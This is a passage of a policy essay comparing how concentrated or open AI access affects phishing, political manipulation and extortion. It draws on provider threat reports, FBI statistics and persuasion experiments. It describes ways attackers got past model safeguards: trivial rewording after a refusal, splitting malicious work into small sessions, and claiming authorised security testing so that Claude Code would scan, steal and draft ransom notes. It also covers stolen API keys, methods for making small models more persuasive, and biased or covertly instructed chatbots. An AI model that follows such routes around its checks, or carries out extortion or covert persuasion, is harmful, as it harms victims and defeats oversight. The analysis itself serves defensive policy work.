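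Some criminals use closed models without realising it. Sellers on underground markets advertised a tool called Xanthorox as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could produce malware and phishing messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google investigated and found that it relied on commercial AI services whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Security Affairs' *Google* adds that most attackers cannot build their own models and so depend on established services such as Google's Gemini. This is fairly good evidence that providers with safeguards still have some control over the criminal market. But downloading a model takes much less skill than building one, and Google can trace a tool that calls its service far more easily than it can find a model on a laptop.

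OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who combine several AI models, mostly fitting AI into methods they already had. OpenAI later banned a Cambodian network that used both ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency and lure young men in Indonesia (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026).

A user refused by one model can easily turn to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Its developers programmed it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The same report describes a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, which a consultant designed with Claude's help but which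 runs on local models. Banning the consultant ended Claude's involvement but left the finished system running. A phishing tool built the same way would also keep working after a ban. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they are better evidence that such misuse can happen than of how often it does.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) takes a somewhat wider view because it draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on the misuse of Gemini. Investigators can study a break-in whichever model the attacker used, though the text of an email rarely reveals which model wrote it. The report describes attackers moving to AI on an industrial scale.

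According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), victims filed 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, more than about any other crime, and reported losses from all online crime totaled $20.9 billion. The center's annual report included a section on AI for the first time. There were 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of the total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, which leaves about $260 million for phishing and everything else.

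iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. For phishing they almost certainly are, because the victim of a well-written email can't tell whether a person, a chatbot or a model on a laptop wrote it, while someone who lost money to a faked video may later work out what happened. Some phishing may also be counted under other categories. For example, a false invoice that begins with a stolen password may be recorded as business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier, and which cost victims $3 billion by IC3's count.

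MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. That ratio leaves out scammers whom OpenAI did not recognise. It also counts uses rather than victims, and one scammer may write to thousands of people while a cautious user checks a single message.

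The evidence suggests that many criminals still used commercial services in 2025 and 2026, probably because the services are convenient and good. Blocking more would not necessarily stop those criminals, because the share of attackers using local models depends partly on how strict the providers are, and the Braunschweig test suggests that a competent attacker loses very little by switching.

### One message and many accounts

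A provider often can't tell from a single request whether the user intends fraud. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused when asked explicitly for a phishing email, but usually wrote one after a trivial rewording. The models never refused to research the targets. This supports Anderljung and Hazell's doubt that a developer can tell a fraudulent message from marketing.

Phishing can become distinguishable from legitimate use across many requests. A recruiter might ask for 5,000 personalized emails on behalf of one employer. An account that asks for 5,000 emails in the names of invented staff at a dozen institutions looks very different, even if each email reads as harmless. Providers can also compare accounts with outside information. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts in which somebody had registered with an email address that had reportedly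 also sent phishing messages.

Anthropic's dating-app case shows how much a provider can see this way. Over two weeks in April 2026, the company found that one app studio was behind more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of over 20 apps. The personas were chatting with at least 25,000 people who had been told the service was fully human. A single conversation might have looked like ordinary flirting.

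Attackers can respond to safeguards by splitting the work into smaller tasks. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build a phishing site and malware through a series of ordinary-looking web design tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent once the operator had split the work across smaller sessions. A provider can try to link the tasks if they are all on its own servers. If the attacker spreads them across five providers, each has a fifth of the evidence unless they share it.

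Email companies also see patterns, whichever model wrote the messages. The university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. But Czybik and colleagues point out that the same invented senders kept appearing, so a filter could have used their names to catch the campaign. A careful attacker would vary the names, which would take some time and money.

### The four arrangements compared

When only a few providers offer capable models and guard them, they can notice a phishing campaign while the attacker is still preparing it. This helps most against attackers who need the best models for more than writing. Anthropic found a group, which it links to Russian espionage, using Claude to set up web addresses for phishing, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Running such an operation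 takes a more capable model than writing a good email does, so guarded models may keep their advantage over widely available ones for longer in this kind of work.

Open-weight models remove that early warning. Phishing requires little hardware. The Braunschweig models are small enough to run on a good personal computer, so a fraudster does not need a hosting company that might be watching.

Many narrow systems would mainly lower the skill needed for phishing. The Braunschweig software was a chain of small models, one of which the researchers had trained to write these emails. They did not publish the code, because criminals could have used it directly and it had few harmless uses. Heiding and colleagues use the high click rate from their own study and the median marketing rate to estimate that an attacker who builds such a tool alone must target about 9,900 people to recover the cost. If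 100 criminals shared the cost of one tool, each would need to target only about 100 people, so tailored campaigns against small firms and local clubs would become worthwhile.

A single dominant provider could in theory see every phishing campaign that used AI, if nobody kept a copy of an older open-weight model. This would not protect against phishing by the provider itself or by the state that controls it. Outsiders learned how the Russian group used Claude because the group relied on an American company that was willing to ban it and publish the details. If a government owned the only capable model, no outside provider could ban it, publish what it did or warn its critics.

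### Defences that work under every arrangement

Some defences do not depend on who holds the model. Sender authentication lets the receiving mail server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. This stops a fraudster from forging a firm's exact address, but not from registering a similar-looking domain and sending messages from it. The Braunschweig messages came from plausible outside domains of this kind.

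Phishing-resistant login protects people even after they click a phishing link. A passkey or physical security key works only with the genuine website, so a fake site cannot collect anything the attacker could use on the real one. It is probably the strongest protection against stolen passwords, however convincing the email. However, the Russian group abused a legitimate sign-in process in which victims unknowingly give the attacker's device access to their account, and an organisation has to restrict that process separately. A secure login also does not stop a bookkeeper from paying a false invoice. A rule that staff must ring the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details would help prevent this.

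Defenders can also use AI to filter email. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it flagged about 97% of the phishing, including every message AI had written. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI emails the researchers had sent to their volunteers, so the choice of model matters. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. Even at 1%, a firm that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would hold back 100 of them.

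Screening 1,000 emails cost $3 to $9, less than the $30 an attacker would pay to write 1,000 tailored ones. But the defender has to screen all the mail, so if one email in 100 is phishing, the defender pays $300 to $900 for every 1,000 phishing emails screened. Heiding and colleagues still estimate that most of the models would prevent more losses than they cost to run.

A mail filter also works against attackers who run AI models on their own computers, where no provider can block them. If half of all attackers use local models, a provider that blocks 80% of the phishing written with its own model leaves 6,000 of the 10,000 clicks. A mail filter that catches 80% of all phishing messages leaves 2,000, even if every attacker switches to a local model.

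## Manipulation: many small persuaders or one dominant provider

Someone who wants to swing an election has to change what many people believe, whereas a phisher only needs each victim to do one thing, such as click a link. AI could make swinging an election easier by letting thousands of groups run influence campaigns that once took a large staff, or by letting one company tilt the answers that much of the public reads. Spreading AI among more holders makes the first danger worse and the second less likely.

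*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion, which covers honest argument as well as lies. Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something false. Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their judgement, for instance by hiding who is speaking or playing on a fear. A chatbot that says which candidate it works for and gives true reasons for a tax cut persuades without deceiving or manipulating. A thousand fake accounts that post only true statements still deceive readers about how many of their neighbours agree. A writing assistant that quietly suggests arguments for one side can manipulate its users even if everything it writes is true.

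Some of this persuasion is ordinary politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns experimented with AI text conversations before the American midterm elections of November 2026, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A provider that refused all political persuasion would therefore turn away many legitimate customers. However, Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that such chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign would not endorse.

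### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, which was run by the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. In the experiment, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

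A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. The table shows how many points each change added. Its baselines come from Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted manuscript.

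| Change | Effect without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more compute in the main training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, with closed models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue from facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
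| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the main phase. That later training mattered more than size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. A company with good private training methods might therefore have a larger advantage in persuasion than one that merely has more chips.

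Personal information helped surprisingly little, although it sometimes included a participant's age, gender and party as well as their opinion on the issue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But tailoring nearly doubled the click rate in the Braunschweig phishing test. A likely reason for the difference is that a phishing email only has to look relevant for a few seconds, whereas a good argument about tax works on many kinds of people.

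### Can a small model keep up?

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, moved people by about 6 points on its own. With the second model picking its replies, it moved them by about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concluded that extra training can make tiny, freely available models as persuasive as the huge closed ones.

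That overstates the results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, so the small model had caught up with an older closed model but not with the best. Training open-weight models on about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference to their persuasiveness. The gain came from the picker, which chose from at least 12 draft replies at each turn the one most likely to change the participant's mind. The picker was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service, so a propagandist who copied the method exactly would send every conversation to OpenAI, which could notice the pattern and close the account.

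To avoid that, the propagandist would need an open-weight picker, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. They trained theirs on 56,283 conversations in which people reported their opinions before and after. Collecting that many is expensive, but one group could do it once and share the picker with everyone. A campaign can also do without a picker, since the small model alone had about half the effect of the best closed model, and telling a model to argue from facts is free.

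Guarded access denies people who use narrow systems some advantage in persuasion, but not a decisive one, because a campaign with a model half as persuasive can make up the difference by talking to twice as many people.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also had an AI system with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample of the claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

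Persuasive models made many more claims, and some of the extra ones were wrong. The researchers estimated that a system with every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. This is modestly reassuring, because an honest campaigner with plenty of evidence need not lose to a liar. But someone spreading a false accusation has little true evidence to offer, and the audience may not notice that the claims are false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that found almost no relation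 between the share of claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Messages sent and minds changed

In those later experiments, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI immediately wrote almost 300. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

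The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the participants had volunteered for paid studies, and most voters will not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

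Real campaigns often fail at that stage. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite this case but think AI could remove some of the limits of running an operation by hand. They describe a "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal with little human supervision. The accounts keep their identities and memories, vary their wording, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms. Such a swarm could test thousands of messages and drop the ones that fail.

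An operator with many fake accounts could also change minds without winning any argument, because people often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. In a local forum with 1,000 active members, for example, one operator could run 200 of the accounts and have them all praise the same candidate. The accounts can use different slang, disagree about football and join months apart, so that readers take them for independent people.

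The technical parts of such swarms exist, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, reports that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The paper distinguishes these swarms from older botnets and from campaigns in which people use AI to write their posts. Counting all AI-written propaganda as the work of swarms would greatly exaggerate how far the technology has spread.

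An operation in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge influence from output. The day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people watched it in a day, before the social network X suspended the account. Independent researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. The view count doesn't show how many viewers could vote in Texas, how many believed the accusation, or how many of those who believed it had been planning to vote for Talarico.

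### When rival campaigns meet

If anyone can run a persuasive model, both sides of a dispute will. If one campaign wins 5,000 voters for a new tax and its rival wins 5,000 against it, the result of the vote stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents, which would make the contest more equal.

Opposing campaigns cancel each other out only partly, however. To cancel fully, they would have to reach similar numbers of persuadable people, and the side with more money or fewer scruples may reach more. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, because posts that provoke outrage tend to spread further and honest groups will not impersonate people. Some campaigns also have no rival. For example, a false story about a local judge may hurt the judge without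 giving anyone a reason to pay for a reply.

Even a perfect balance between the two sides does not make their claims more accurate. If each side's chatbot makes six false claims in a conversation, a voter who talks to both hears twelve false claims.

Fake accounts can reduce trust no matter which persuader wins. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they have reason to doubt the real ones, and a politician can dismiss genuine critics as bots. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may even welcome exposure, since news that a forum was full of fakes helps them undermine trust. People may then retreat to private groups, or listen mainly to celebrities and officials whose identity they can check. Verified journalism might also gain, so people who stop trusting strangers online may still trust some sources.

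### One provider, many readers

A provider already has an audience, because people come to it for help with emails, essays and searches. Most of them are not expecting anyone to try to persuade them.

Experiments on opinionated writing assistants began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society while a model suggested text. Of those who received suggestions favouring social media, 45% said afterwards that it was good for society, while people who wrote without an opinionated model were evenly divided.

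In a larger test in March 2026, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and standardised tests, and gave some of them a deliberately biased autocomplete tool. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those people ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not protect them. According to the study's abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, the same arguments had more effect as autocomplete suggestions than as plain text.

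Half a point is about an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5, so the effect is roughly as large as that of a nine-minute political conversation with a good model. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people, questions and scales. Naaman's team also didn't study a commercial product, so their results show what a biased assistant could do but aren't evidence that any provider has biased one.

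Other products offer the same opportunity. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, and they moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without being told which kind they had. The biased chatbots influenced their decisions.

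There are real cases of a provider changing everyone's answers at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions the model receives before answering. Two months later Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that it was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

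Users caught these changes quickly because the answers were so odd. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 was much harder to notice. In the *Science* experiments, the new version was more persuasive and less truthful, though there is no sign that OpenAI intended either change. The result means that a routine update can change how a product used by hundreds of millions of people argues, without anyone intending it. But the researchers had asked the model to persuade people, so the result does not mean that its ordinary answers became propaganda.

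### Reach times effect

The two dangers can go into one sum:

net change = sum over all persuaders of (people reached × share who switch × direction)

Direction is +1 for one side and −1 for the other. The provider's advantage is mostly in the first term. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026. About half used chatbots, but only 8% used them for information about that year's elections.

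In a hypothetical country of 100 million voters with the same habits, 8 million ask chatbots about an election. A campaign sends 2 million texts, and 1% of the recipients, or 20,000 people, hold a full conversation with its chatbot. Of those, 2% change their vote. A biased provider has to keep its users' trust, so it persuades much more gently and changes the vote of only 0.5% of those who ask it about the election.

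| Case | People reached | Net votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 20,000 | 400 |
| 100 campaigns, all on one side | 2 million | 40,000 |
| 100 campaigns, 60 against 40 | 2 million | 8,000 |
| One provider with 60% of election users | 4.8 million | 24,000 |
| One provider with 20% of election users | 1.6 million | 8,000 |
| Two providers with 30% each and opposite biases | 4.8 million | 0 |

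The dominant provider is only a quarter as persuasive per person as the hundred campaigns, but it changes three times as many votes because the campaigns work against each other and the provider is unopposed. It would change as many votes as the campaigns if it swayed one user in 600. If all the campaigns were on one side, they would change more votes than the provider.

The two percentages of people who switch are guesses. The provider's could be close to zero if its chatbot declines to recommend candidates. It could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot for writing or searching and never asks about an election. If the provider had 60% of the 50 million chatbot users and swayed one in 1,000 of them through everyday use, that alone would change 30,000 votes. Naaman makes the same point about close elections: "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

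A provider whose users come back every day can also renew a persuasive effect that fades within months, which a campaign that gets only one conversation with each voter can't do.

### Who would notice?

Social media platforms are best placed to detect influence campaigns because they can see which accounts post together, share connections or repeat each other. Traditional detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be coincidence. AI helps operators evade them by giving every account its own style and schedule, though the accounts must still push the same message to be useful. Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. They also want outside audits of the platforms, partly because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Grassroots protests also produce bursts of similar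 posts, so detectors will sometimes flag real citizens.

As with phishing, a closed model's provider may also notice the campaign, for instance when one customer writes as 500 different people. If the campaign uses an open-weight model, only the platforms are left to detect it.

A platform cannot detect a biased provider, because there are no fake accounts to find. Each user sees only their own answers, and Naaman's participants mostly thought the biased suggestions were balanced. Outsiders have to detect the bias by putting the same questions to many models. In one such audit, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left.

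Audit results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. The studio Convovo, with Tapan Parikh of Cornell, told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. But Parikh's team used the developer API and forbade the models to hedge. The consumer apps refused to answer, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple tricks got similar recommendations from the apps, and that the same leanings might show up in less direct questions, such as which issues matter most.

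Web searches also affected the result. Without them, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. The bias may therefore come from the model, its sources or text that the provider inserts, and an auditor who tests only the model would miss the last two.

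Audit results can even point in opposite directions. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the Stanford audit, reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the models available by late summer 2025. A year later, a newer Grok chose Republicans almost every time. The model had changed, and so had the task, from explaining contested issues to picking candidates. An audit is therefore good evidence about one version on one kind of question. To catch a sudden change, auditors would have to repeat the same questions every week, through both the app and the developer connection, and keep some secret so that a provider could not prepare for them.

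Publicizing a model's bias may make it less persuasive, even if the provider does nothing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. This effect protects people from a slanted provider, but a false accusation of bias would equally make an accurate chatbot less able to correct their misconceptions.

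### What competition cures

When several providers are of similar size, each has less influence than a dominant one would. In the worked example, cutting a provider's share from 60% to 20% cuts its effect by two-thirds, and opposite biases cancel. Competition also lets auditors compare providers' answers. If five providers disagree, it is obvious that someone is choosing how to answer, which users might mistake for common sense if there were only one provider. Users who dislike what they learn can switch to another provider.

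But people leave a provider only if they notice its lean, and comparing models won't reveal a lean that every provider shares. The Stanford raters saw a shared lean across companies that compete fiercely, perhaps because those companies train on similar text in similar ways. The Washington Post also found that all the chatbots it tested leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A lean perceived by American raters doesn't prove error, since an accurate answer may happen to please one party, but it does show that eight companies don't necessarily provide eight independent views.

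Competing providers might also divide the public, with each side choosing the chatbot that flatters it. Average opinion could then stay the same while people's opinions move further apart. There is some evidence against this. Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want a chatbot that simply echoed them, according to the Stanford audit's co-author. But people may keep using a chatbot that echoes them even if they tell researchers they don't want one.

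Competition also doesn't protect the sources that all models draw on. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, when hardly anything reliable had been published yet. A small group had reached the users of two very large companies without having to persuade either company, and those users saw its claim as an AI's answer instead of a stranger's post. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Russian network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that programs collecting text for AI training will pick them up. Ordinary candidates have also started writing material meant to win chatbots' recommendations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.

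Finally, separate companies can take direction from the same source. President Trump has signed an order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Mediaite). The order does not cover what companies offer the public. But if a government decided what counts as neutral and every provider applied that standard to all its products, answers could shift together however many providers there were. A newspaper or library can protect itself from sudden changes by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which nobody can alter from outside. The copy would still have any slant the developer trained into it.

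## Coercion: extortion by many, leverage held by few

Coercion means getting someone to comply by threatening them. Unlike persuasion, it can work without changing the victim's beliefs, because the victim complies out of fear. Some coercion is lawful, such as the threat of penalties from tax offices and courts. Extortion is the criminal use of threats to get money or another benefit. Cheap AI might let many more people commit extortion, while control over a widely used AI service could give one company or government leverage over everyone who depends on it.

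### What makes a threat work

Someone who makes a threat needs the ability to do harm, and the victim has to believe that they would really do it. It also helps to know what the victim fears and how much they can pay. Finally, the victim has to believe that complying will end the matter. As a rough formula:

most a victim would pay = loss from the harm × (chance of harm after refusing − chance of harm after paying)

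Suppose a clinic would lose $400,000 if thieves published its patients' records. If it sees an 80% chance of publication after refusing and a 30% chance after paying, it should pay no more than $200,000. If it expects the thieves to publish either way, it should pay nothing.

AI adds most to extortionists' ability to harm, by helping them break into computers or fabricate images, and to their knowledge of the victim, because a model can read stolen files far faster than a person. It adds less to their credibility, since a sample of stolen files proves the theft whoever committed it. It may even weaken the promise to stop, because a newcomer who needed AI to commit the crime has no reputation to protect. An established gang has some reason to keep its word, since future victims may hear if it doesn't.

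### Data extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal told the model that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of using ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays.

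Claude also read the victims' financial accounts to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. The ransom notes quoted each victim's finances and staff numbers, warned of penalties under its industry's rules, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's reconstruction of one note lists the stolen files and offers a sample, names the kinds of regulators, competitors and journalists who would receive them, presents the demand as a fraction of the likely losses, and promises to destroy the data after payment.

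That promise was unreliable. A reconstructed plan for extorting an organisation with donors included options to blackmail the biggest donors at the same time and to sell the data if the main demand failed. Anthropic reports the demands but not whether anyone paid.

By 2026 the demands and the thefts had grown. Anthropic later described a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by extorting the victim or selling the data. Other accounts belonged to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for threatening to leak victims' data unless they pay. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to increase the pressure. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging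 to about 200 of its customers. This kind of theft makes the threat much stronger because the customers' secrets could be leaked as well as the company's own.

Nobody knows how much extortion involves AI. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and rated 33% of those from the first half of the study as medium risk or higher, compared with 56% from the second half. The rating reflects the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the possible damage, so it does not measure how many attacks succeeded. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network, which data thieves often have to do.

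The FBI's complaint centre received 89,129 complaints about extortion of all kinds in 2025, according to Help Net Security. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts more than 3,600 ransomware complaints, with losses of just over $32 million. The average of about $9,000 per complaint is implausibly low, given that a single criminal may demand $2 million. The total normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss. The FBI also identified 63 new ransomware variants that year. A new variant is not necessarily a new gang, but victims have less reason to trust the promises of a gang whose name they do not recognise.

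### What guarding a model achieves against data thieves

Breaking into a company takes a more capable model than writing a phishing email, so a provider with safeguards has a better chance of hindering break-ins. Anthropic banned the accounts in the 2025 case and began developing a classifier for similar activity. But this advantage lasts only until open-weight models are capable enough. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Mythos 5 is far better at hacking than any model the 2025 criminal could have used. An extortionist who can pay for the servers no longer needs a closed model to repeat that operation.

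Some of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 cases used its models through stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key lets a customer's software use a provider's model, with the use charged to the customer. In one case an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business. Identity checks do not stop this, because they verify the customer and not the person using the stolen key. Monitoring still can, because every request passes through the provider's servers.

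Backups help less against data theft than against ransomware. A hospital with a good copy of its records can rebuild locked computers without paying, but the copy doesn't protect records that a thief already has. To reduce that threat, the hospital has to keep less data, divide its network so that one stolen password opens less of it, or encrypt its files so that a thief can't read them.

### Fabricated sexual images

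Sexual extortion, often called sextortion, is a threat to share intimate images of someone unless they pay or send more images. Blackmailers once had to trick the victim into sending a picture, or steal one. With an image model, they can make a convincing fake from an ordinary photograph, such as one on a school website, so almost anyone with a public photograph is a possible target.

Fabrication also makes the extortionist's promise to stop worthless, because someone who deletes a fake can make another in a minute, and so can anyone else with the original photograph. By the formula, the victim should pay nothing. But a frightened 15-year-old with an hour to decide is unlikely to reason that way, and the picture harms them whether or not classmates believe it.

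According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025 and referred over 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Extortion was the most common crime reported by people aged 17 or younger, with 5,151 complaints. These figures include cases involving real images as well as fabricated ones, so they don't measure how much AI has added to the crime. Many victims could not tell investigators which tool the blackmailer had used. Others may never report the crime because they are ashamed or frightened.

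Most of the tools are narrow systems, such as deepfake apps, but large providers have contributed too. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that European lawmakers agreed on the ban after worldwide outrage over sexual images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made of people without their consent. Having few providers protects against this abuse only if those providers refuse to take part in it.

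The ban covers systems that generate sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), companies may not sell systems in the EU that are meant to produce such content or that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The safety requirement matters most for general models, since a chatbot company can truthfully say it never meant its product for undressing people. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the *AI Act*, said that the apps affect "overwhelmingly women".

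The EU banned nudification apps in a wider set of amendments to its AI Act, which were signed on July 8, 2026 and took effect on July 27, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on December 2 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), too recently for anyone to know how well it works. It will probably do most to reduce casual abuse, such as by a teenager who would use an app if it were easy to find. It won't stop a criminal outside Europe who already has a modified open-weight image model. To deal with that criminal, police need victims to come forward, and platforms need to remove the images and accounts quickly.

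### The Fable 5 shutdown

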